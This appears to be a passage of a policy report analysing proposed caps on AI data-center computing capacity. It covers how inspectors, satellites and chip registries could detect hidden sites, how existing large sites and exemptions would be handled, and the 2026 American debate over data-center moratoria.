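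The layers that depend on people could start almost at once. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the three technical layers until researchers have solved a long list of problems, including how to build sensors and chips that rival governments would both trust. A capacity cap could take effect before most of that work is done. Scher and Thiergart similarly rate a registry as highly feasible in under a year and consider physical inspections possible today, but they put secure location reports from the chips themselves at least two years away.

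Counting chips still requires access that governments may refuse. Some large data centers run classified networks, and a military may not want a foreign inspector to know how many chips it has. MIRI's draft would allow less intrusive methods at sensitive sites, but acknowledges that other countries may see such exceptions as unfair.

### Looking for sites that nobody declared

Inspections of declared sites can work perfectly and still miss a violation elsewhere. In Iraq in the late 1980s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concentrated on declared facilities, which contributed to their failure to detect a secret nuclear weapons program, as Avellar and Grunewald recount. The agency has since drawn on a much wider range of information about each country.

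Koopmanschap and Barten study where the search for hidden AI chips would fail. They start from the principle that anyone with enough capacity to violate an agreement must be under some form of control. They then divide enforcement into three problems: keeping controlled facilities from breaking the rules, ensuring that new chips go only to those facilities, and finding the existing chips that remain outside them.

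They compared eight proposals, including those by Baker and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart, and sorted the measures in them under these headings. They then asked whether each measure would keep working as the site needed for a violation got smaller. The proposals focus mostly on controlling known facilities. Seven of the eight include on-site inspectors, but the plans by Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues contain no measure for finding hidden sites.

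The size of a data center matters most when inspectors are looking for hidden sites, because smaller sites are harder to notice. Inspectors can monitor a known chip whether it sits among a hundred others or a hundred thousand, and the chip supply chain has so few suppliers that governments could track new chips in any quantity.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that data centers can be identified in satellite images down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts. A site of that size needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor space but has cooling equipment normally found on much larger buildings. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container.

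Electricity records are also more useful for finding large data centers than small ones. One estimate is that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide exceed 10 megawatts, few enough to examine one by one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 exceed 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses in the United States alone are large enough that their electricity use could include a load of that size. Even a steady 10-megawatt load could belong to a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine, so the records can narrow a search but can't confirm what a site is used for.

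All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think facilities at the upper end of that range would be hard to hide.

Sales records offer another way to look for undeclared sites. Epoch AI traced 78 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster. If each chip were as fast as an H100, a million of them would run at 10^21 FLOP/s, two-thirds of the speed of Colossus 2. Nobody is likely to hide a cluster nearly that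 big in one place, but the same chips could fill a hundred sites at ControlAI's hard limit.

It is also possible to know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI's catalog of data centers, which covers only large sites, accounts for 15 percent of the 20.2 million chips.

The 10,000 figure deserves less confidence than its frequent use here might suggest, because it rests on a single study. Joshua Clymer tested a program that recognizes data centers in satellite images. It found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this shows detection is possible at 10 megawatts but does not show that it is impossible below that. Four sites are a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public does. Scher and colleagues give a similar estimate, which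 adds some support, but it is a judgment rather than a test result.

### The proposed limits and the detectable range

The next table compares these findings with the levels in the proposals. The power figures are for H100s, which use about one kilowatt each, including the rest of the server. The last two entries in the fourth column extend Koopmanschap and Barten's reasoning about very small sites.

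| Level | Role in the proposals | Power | If nobody hides the site | If somebody does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP/s | Aguirre's ban | 100 MW | Easy to find | Difficult to hide, but possible |
| 10^19 FLOP/s | ControlAI's ban | 10 MW | Mostly possible to find | May stay hidden |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | Aguirre's stricter verification | 1 MW | Much harder to find | Likely to stay hidden |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | ControlAI's license | 0.1 MW | No distinctive outward sign | Likely to stay hidden |
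| 16 H100-equivalents | MIRI's monitoring | 0.016 MW | No distinctive outward sign | Likely to stay hidden |

Satellites can find data centers large enough to reach either hard limit on speed, but those at the thresholds for licensing or monitoring are all too small. A government that adopted *A Narrow Path* could expect to notice an openly built site that broke the ban, but it would have to learn about an unlicensed site with 1,000 chips from sales records or people.

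The lower of the two caps is safer if everyone complies, but it gives a hidden site a larger advantage. A secret facility of 100,000 H100-equivalents would only just reach a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, so its owner could hide the work but not train faster than the largest lawful site. Under a cap of 10^19, the same facility could finish a prohibited training run ten times as fast as a lawful one could.

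MIRI's 16-chip threshold requires searching for much smaller sites. Scher and colleagues rate satellites as very useful only for sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. For smaller sites, they rely on mandatory reporting, sales records, whistleblowers and black-market monitoring. Governments could also buy chips from small owners or offer cheap electricity to those who move them into a monitored facility. These methods can reach small clusters, but their success depends on how many people know about a cluster and are willing to talk, and nobody can measure that in advance.

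### Efficient chips and shrinking sites

Satellites detect a data center's heat and power meters measure its electricity use, but a cap limits its computing capacity. As chips improve, a site can do more computing with the same power. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart cited an estimate that AI chips' performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. The table applies this rate to sites at the two proposed hard limits, starting from the efficiency of Colossus 2. The last column shows the capacity of a site that draws 10 megawatts, roughly the smallest that satellites can reliably find.

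| Years from now | Power at 10^19 FLOP/s | Power at 10^20 FLOP/s | Capacity at 10 megawatts (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5 MW | 85 MW | 12,000 |
| 1 | 5.3 MW | 53 MW | 19,000 |
| 2 | 3.3 MW | 33 MW | 30,000 |
| 3 | 2.1 MW | 21 MW | 48,000 |
| 5 | 0.8 MW | 8 MW | 123,000 |

With chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2, a site at ControlAI's hard limit would already draw slightly less than 10 megawatts. In three years, a site could reach almost five times that limit before it was large enough for satellites to find. A site at a cap of 10^20 would remain detectable for four to five years.

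The range closes faster if the government also lowers the cap to offset better algorithms. If the cap fell threefold a year while chips became 1.6 times as efficient, the power a site needs to reach the cap would fall almost fivefold a year. With a cap that started at 10^20 FLOP/s, that power would drop below 10 megawatts after about 16 months. Lowering the cap would preserve its effect on operators who comply, but violators would be harder to catch because their sites could use less power.

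### The pull toward smaller sites

The cap would change what inspectors have to look for. Today's largest data centers are easy to see from above, but their owners would have to spread the chips over many smaller sites.

Worldwide, 20.2 million chips as fast as an H100 would fill about 200 sites at the higher cap or 2,000 at the lower one. Scher and colleagues note that the IAEA monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities. On that scale, inspecting 200 data centers looks manageable, but inspecting 2,000 would take an organization larger than any that now does this kind of work. Most of those 2,000 sites would also be too small for satellites to pick out reliably.

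A low cap would make violations easier to spot. If every lawful AI data center drew less than 10 megawatts, any larger one that a satellite found would probably be a violation, and inspectors would not first have to learn how many chips it had declared. They would still have to rule out data centers that do other work. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart cited an estimate that AI used less than a fifth of data centers' electricity.

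MIRI's draft takes the opposite approach. It bars countries from keeping AI chips in so many places that monitoring becomes infeasible, and it lets the technical body order further consolidation. It might also require that inspectors be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. Under this approach, a large site is easier to monitor, and easier to disable if its owner breaks the agreement. A government with a capacity cap could adopt part of the idea by allowing capped sites only in a few districts. That would shorten inspectors' journeys, but it would also put the sites close together, so joining them into one cluster would take less fiber.

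### Following chips instead of buildings

Because small sites are so hard to find, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory and using searches for secret data centers as a supplement. Their example is a training run divided among 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think a state could probably keep each one secret if it already had the chips. Hiding 100,000 chips from a registry that starts at the factory would be much harder. They think searching for buildings might be enough if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered, so this approach suits a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s better than one of 10^19.

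*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) adds that training across sites is less efficient than training at one, so a violator who spreads out needs more chips in total and has more to hide from the registry. Epoch AI's figures for low-communication training suggest that this effect is modest for a small number of sites. The paper's stronger point is that if most chips regularly reported their location, many of them stopping at once would itself be a warning.

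A registry could also make the search for hidden sites temporary. Koopmanschap and Barten reason that if every new chip goes to a known facility, officials need to find only the chips that were already missing when the agreement began. Those include smuggled chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, enough to fill 10 to 100 sites at ControlAI's hard limit.

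It is uncertain how long the missing chips would matter. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years. But owners usually retire chips because newer ones are cheaper to run, and a violator who can't buy newer ones has no reason to retire the old ones. If hidden chips failed as rarely as those at the American supercomputing center, a cluster of 10,000 would lose fewer than 150 in three years. If algorithms improved threefold a year over the same period, the cluster could then do what takes 270,000 H100s today.

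## Costs, exemptions and political positions

A government that adopted one of the proposed caps would first have to decide what to do about data centers that already exceed it. By the end of May 2026, Epoch AI's catalog listed more than 20 data centers above 100,000 H100-equivalents, which corresponds to Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^20 FLOP/s. One was in China, Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, with about 130,000. Every operating site in the catalog exceeded ControlAI's proposed hard limit of 10,000, and the smallest had about 32,000.

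### Four options for existing sites

Colossus 2 shows what each option would involve under a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s.

The government could exempt an existing data center that exceeds the limit. The owner would lose nothing, but the site could still complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 20 days, and no newcomer could lawfully build a rival to it. The law would also have to define what is exempt, because operators replace chips and servers every three to six years, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026). An exemption for the building would let the owner keep increasing its capacity by installing faster chips, while an exemption for only the chips already installed would lapse as the owner retired them.

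A Dutch case shows how a project can avoid a restriction through both an exemption for older plans and division into separate data centers on paper. In 2022 the Netherlands banned new "hyperscale" data centers, very large sites that serve a single user, outside two areas. A developer is nevertheless building three 85-meter towers in Amsterdam, all for Microsoft, according to Techzine's *Microsoft leases new hyperscale data center in Amsterdam*. The province approved each tower as a separate data center, none of which met the legal criteria for a hyperscale. It later said the project could be considered a single data center, but pointed out that the first plans dated from 2016, before the ban.

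The government could instead make the owner switch off the excess chips, about 93 percent of the total. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data center with recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month. At that rate, the owner of Colossus 2 would forgo about $2.3 billion a month. In practice the owner would move or sell the idle chips. This would preserve most of the investment, because computing equipment makes up 70 to 80 percent of the cost of an AI data center. But the owner would still have spent roughly $7 billion to $10 billion on the unused buildings, power systems and cooling, and the chips would need about fourteen new sites.

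Splitting the network would probably be cheaper. The owner would leave the chips in place but divide them into fifteen clusters with no fast links between them. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the cost at an existing site. The data center could keep serving users almost as before, so the main loss would be the ability to do very large training runs. The split would satisfy the law only if the law defined a data center by its network connections, and the owner could reverse it by reconnecting the cables.

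The last option is to leave the site intact and monitor it continuously, as MIRI would. The AI Futures Project's Plan A is similar. Chip factories, buyers and data centers would register with the government and submit to inspections, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The chips would eventually carry software that lets either China or the United States halt them at any time. *Keep the Future Human* describes a metered version, in which a user gets permission for a set amount of training or inference and has to ask again when it runs out.

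| Option for Colossus 2 | Main cost | Lawful uses that remain | Time for a run of 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt it | None for the owner | All | 20 days |
| Switch off the excess | About $2.3 billion a month in revenue | Work that fits on 100,000 H100-equivalents | 290 days, or 20 if the owner switches the chips back on |
| Move the excess to other sites | $7 billion to $10 billion in unused facilities, plus the new sites | Inference and smaller runs at full scale | 290 days, or 20 to 33 if the owner links the sites |
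| Split the network | No published estimate | Inference and smaller runs at full scale | 290 days, or 20 after reconnection |
| Monitor continuously | Inspectors and secure equipment | Whatever the inspectors approve | 20 days, unless someone stops it |

Only moving the chips to other sites creates a delay that the owner can't undo at the original site. A government that mainly fears a company breaking the law might accept a split network with inspectors watching the cables. A government that fears another government would have reason to insist on moving the chips, although new fiber between the sites could still undo much of the delay.

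### What companies gain from large sites

Large sites make it easier to train large models, but it is less clear whether they are also much cheaper to build and run. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data center over twelve years in ten countries, and they value the American version at about $10 billion. A site at 10^20 FLOP/s would be close to that size, so a cap at Aguirre's level would still leave companies with sites worth building. A site at ControlAI's limit would need less than a tenth of the power, which is too far from the modeled case for the result to apply.

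The model also suggests that a single large campus saves money mostly on the 20 to 30 percent of the capital cost that does not go to chips and servers, which cost about the same at any site. If that part cost 50 percent more at small sites, the total would rise by 10 to 15 percent.

Delay could matter more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that opening a year late costs a 100-megawatt American site $543 million over its life, compared with $441 million for a doubling of electricity prices and $338 million for the loss of typical state tax incentives. Fifteen small sites need fifteen sets of permits and grid connections. They also need more transformers, and large transformers already take more than two years on average to arrive in North America. But few grids have a gigawatt to spare in one place, so finding 85 megawatts in fifteen places may be quicker. Phillips-Robins and colleagues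 do not compare one large site with several small ones in their model, and they call their conclusions tentative because much of the relevant data is private.

For a company that develops its own models, the largest cost might be slower progress. Better models attract more customers, and in the Carnegie model a 5 percent rise in revenue adds about 8.5 percent to a site's value. But the cap is meant to slow progress toward more powerful models, so its supporters would consider the slowdown a benefit.

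### Exemptions for inference, science and the military

Exempting commercial inference would avoid most of the economic cost of a cap but would also make the cap much less effective. The same chips can train a model one day and serve customers the next, and a company could run thousands of copies of a model as AI researchers and claim the exemption by describing the work as a service to its own staff. Inspectors enforcing the exemption would again have to find out what the chips are computing. An exemption limited to sites divided into bandwidth-limited pods would be safer, but nobody has shown that this works at a full-size site.

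Scientific computing is a smaller problem because few scientific machines are large enough to matter. El Capitan, the American supercomputer, would exceed ControlAI's limit but would need almost two years to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP at 40 percent utilization. An exemption for science could still be abused. Biologists and chemists increasingly train their own AI models, so an AI developer could claim the exemption by working with a university. A rule that exempted named machines, each with a fixed capacity, would be harder to abuse than one that exempted all scientific computing.

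Governments would want an exemption for government and military computing more than any other, but it is also the exemption most likely to destroy an international agreement. If each country exempted its own armed forces, its rivals would have to assume the worst about what those forces were building. The same exemption in a domestic law would be less harmful, though a company could use it to train a prohibited model under a defense contract. Counting military chips toward a declared national total would reduce the risk, but only if rivals could verify the count.

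### If one country acts alone

A cap in one country gives companies a reason to build elsewhere. In the Carnegie model, the United States is the second most attractive of the ten countries, after the United Arab Emirates. If American projects took a year longer, the country would fall to fifth, behind Finland, Canada and India as well. A cap would not have exactly the same effect as a delay, but the ranking shows that companies have alternatives nearly as good as the United States. Epoch AI projects that OpenAI's site in the Emirates, which is already under construction, will reach 2 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2028, 20 times Aguirre's limit.

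Supporters of limits reply that the United States can also restrict the use of chips abroad. The sample plan in *Keep the Future Human* would ask companies to pause very large training runs if they are based in the United States, do business there or use chips made there. The last condition would need to be broader, because factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips. The plan would also tell other countries that the American pause might end if they refused to take similar steps.

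Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont would go further with his *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would halt data center construction and ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. Those laws would have to cover data centers, government approval of AI products, protection against job losses and the sharing of AI companies' wealth. Few countries could meet these conditions soon, so the ban would at first apply to allies as well as rivals.

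Export controls are the most effective response to relocation because so few companies can make advanced chips. They work less well against China, which designs its own chips and has obtained others through smuggling. A country acting alone could therefore stop its own companies from moving to the Emirates or Finland, but could not stop Chinese companies from building above the cap at home.

### Moratoria on new data centers

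Much of the American debate in 2026 has been about moratoria, which temporarily stop the construction of new data centers. Unlike a capacity cap, a moratorium would let Colossus 2 keep running at 15 times Aguirre's limit and would block a new site far below that limit. A cap would also last indefinitely, whereas most moratoria are meant to give officials time to write rules.

Oakland and San Francisco both adopted temporary moratoria on data centers in October. La Nación's *California cities pull the plug on data centers* reports that opponents worry about strained power grids, depleted water supplies, polluted air and jobs lost to AI. None of these concerns depends on how many FLOP/s a site performs, and a cap that replaced one large campus with fifteen smaller ones might cause the same complaints in fifteen towns.

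The table lists the main federal and state measures. The last column converts each power threshold into computing capacity, assuming the efficiency of Colossus 2. Actual capacities would be somewhat lower because part of the power goes to cooling.

| Measure | Power threshold | Status | H100-equivalents at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal bill | Above 20 MW, or any size if used for AI at scale | In committee | About 24,000 |
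| New York's pause | 50 MW | Announced in July 2026 for one year | About 59,000 |
| Texas's grid pause | 75 MW | No public sign by November 28 that it had ended | About 88,000 |
| New Mexico's proposals | Not yet set | Lawmakers drafting for January 2027 | Not applicable |

The thresholds all fall between ControlAI's limit and Aguirre's, but only by coincidence, since legislators chose them with electricity in mind.

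Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York announced the federal bill in March. Unlike the local measures, it is based partly on the dangers of AI itself. Its findings cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out", along with calls to prohibit superintelligence. The bill would stop construction and upgrades until Congress passed laws on AI safety, workers and the effects of data centers, but existing sites could keep operating. It treats connected sites under common control as one data center, which would prevent operators from dividing a data center on paper, as happened in Amsterdam. It has no exemption for science or government, so a liquid-cooled scientific supercomputer that draws more than 20 megawatts would count as an AI data center even if it never ran AI.

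The House version has been in committee since June 24, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). In March, the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to advance and reported that most lawmakers of both parties rejected the idea. The bill's prospects improved in November, when Democrats won both chambers of Congress. On November 17, a group of House Democrats and newly elected members called for its passage, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it, and President Trump could veto it.

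New York was the first state to impose a data center moratorium. Governor Kathy Hochul had ruled one out in May but announced a one-year pause in July, and an August poll found that voters supported it by two to one, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, preferred her order to a stricter bill the legislature had passed. At least 15 other states were considering a ban or moratorium by late October.

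In New Mexico, Governor-elect Deb Haaland has promised to pause new large projects on her first day in office. Legislators are discussing a moratorium of perhaps 18 months, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). Four of them proposed a moratorium in July, but colleagues called it "dead on arrival".

Texas has had two pauses affecting data centers, and National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* warns that reports often confuse them. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers seeking to connect to the state's grid. In response, the grid operator, ERCOT, paused its first group study of large power users and its approvals for data centers of 75 megawatts or more to start drawing power. On September 21, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centers. The agency resumed issuing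 them on November 16, and one of the first went to a $24 billion SpaceX project, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. ERCOT has until December 10 to report its findings, and the utility commission is due to discuss them on December 17.

The queue in Texas helps explain the alarm. By August it held more than 1,800 projects, about 90 percent of them data centers, with requests totaling over 474 gigawatts. The record demand on the Texas grid is a little over 90 gigawatts. Developers will never build many of these projects, but the state could not easily tell which. Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that Abbott lost his bid for reelection on November 3 to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until the legislature passed new laws.

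### ControlAI's objection and the reply

ControlAI, which proposed the lowest hard limit on computing speed, opposes a ban on new American data centers. Leahy and Alfour argue that companies prevented from building would spend their money on better algorithms instead. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model equal to OpenAI's GPT-2 has fallen from about $43,000 to about $73. As algorithms improved, existing data centers could run increasingly powerful models, perhaps including a superintelligence. Companies could also build abroad, and Chinese developers would be unaffected.

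Leahy and Alfour also argue that a ban in one country would be "unilateral disarmament". Computing power has military, scientific and economic uses, so the United States would give up strength in the hope that others would follow. They prefer agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined. But they think any country should ban superintelligence itself, even if it acts alone, because nobody could control such a system.

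The GPT-2 comparison overstates the role of algorithms because it measures cost in dollars, and so includes the benefit of faster and cheaper chips. Algorithms improve about threefold a year and the largest site grows 3.3-fold, so the effective scale of training grows roughly tenfold a year. If a ban froze the size of sites and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, a hundredfold increase would take just over four years instead of two. Such a ban would substantially delay superintelligence but fall well short of stopping it.

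Limiting computing power could also slow progress in algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the transformer's advantage over an older design grew from about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If other methods behave the same way, developers who can't build larger clusters will gain less from each new idea. But Barnett found that many past innovations needed few chips, and a ban on new sites would leave millions of chips available for experiments. Limits are therefore more likely to reduce the gains from using a method at large scale than to slow the research that discovers it.

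Leahy and Alfour's position is consistent with ControlAI's compute license, which would let companies keep building and so would set the United States back far less than a ban. Their position is harder to reconcile with the hard limit in *A Narrow Path*. If the United States adopted that limit alone, it would have to break up existing sites as well as stop new ones, which would put it at a greater disadvantage than a moratorium would. The limit fits their reasoning only as part of an international agreement, and they do suggest export controls on countries that build data centers "above a certain level". Even then, their point about algorithms counts against any fixed limit on computing power. ControlAI would have to answer that it relies mainly on the ban on superintelligence and that the limit only supports the ban.

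### Those who want more capacity

The Trump administration wants companies to build data centers faster. Its national AI framework, released in March, would streamline permits for them, let them generate their own power and favor one federal standard over differing state rules, according to WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze*. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum warned that a moratorium would amount to waving a "surrender flag" to China, and John Fetterman, a Democratic senator from Pennsylvania, agreed.

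The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, says a moratorium would eliminate hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs and reduce local tax revenue by billions. It says American data centers supported 4.7 million jobs in 2023. This industry figure covers all data centers, not only those for AI. The argument applies less to a capacity cap, which would let construction continue at smaller sites.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian countries in AI, though they do not call for a faster buildout overall. They think authoritarian countries would use AI for repression and hide their accidents. They recommend quicker permits and grid connections, especially in allied countries, and advise governments against subsidizing an industry that is already so profitable.

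Their reasoning implies that a cap adopted only by democracies would be dangerous. Even a worldwide cap would narrow the American lead in the computing capacity of individual sites. A limit of 10^20 FLOP/s would cut Colossus 2 to a fifteenth of its capacity and Alibaba's Zhangbei site by less than a quarter, leaving the two equal. The United States would keep its lead in inference because it would still have far more chips in total, but it would lose its lead in the speed of the largest training run at a single site. China might find the cap attractive for that reason, which could make it easier to negotiate but harder to get through Congress.

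### Those who want a slower pace

People who want AI developed more slowly don't necessarily want smaller data centers. Plan A and the Institute for Progress's proposal would both leave large sites in place. That would preserve most of the commercial value that a cap on each site would put at risk, but enforcement would depend on inspectors recognizing forbidden work.

Some heads of AI companies have also conditionally endorsed a slower pace. The findings in Sanders's bill cite Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies had paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said he would favor trying to slow down if other countries did. In these statements, neither man endorses a limit on the size of data centers, and both set the same condition as Leahy and Alfour, that rivals must be bound as well. A cap that one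 country adopted alone would not meet that condition.
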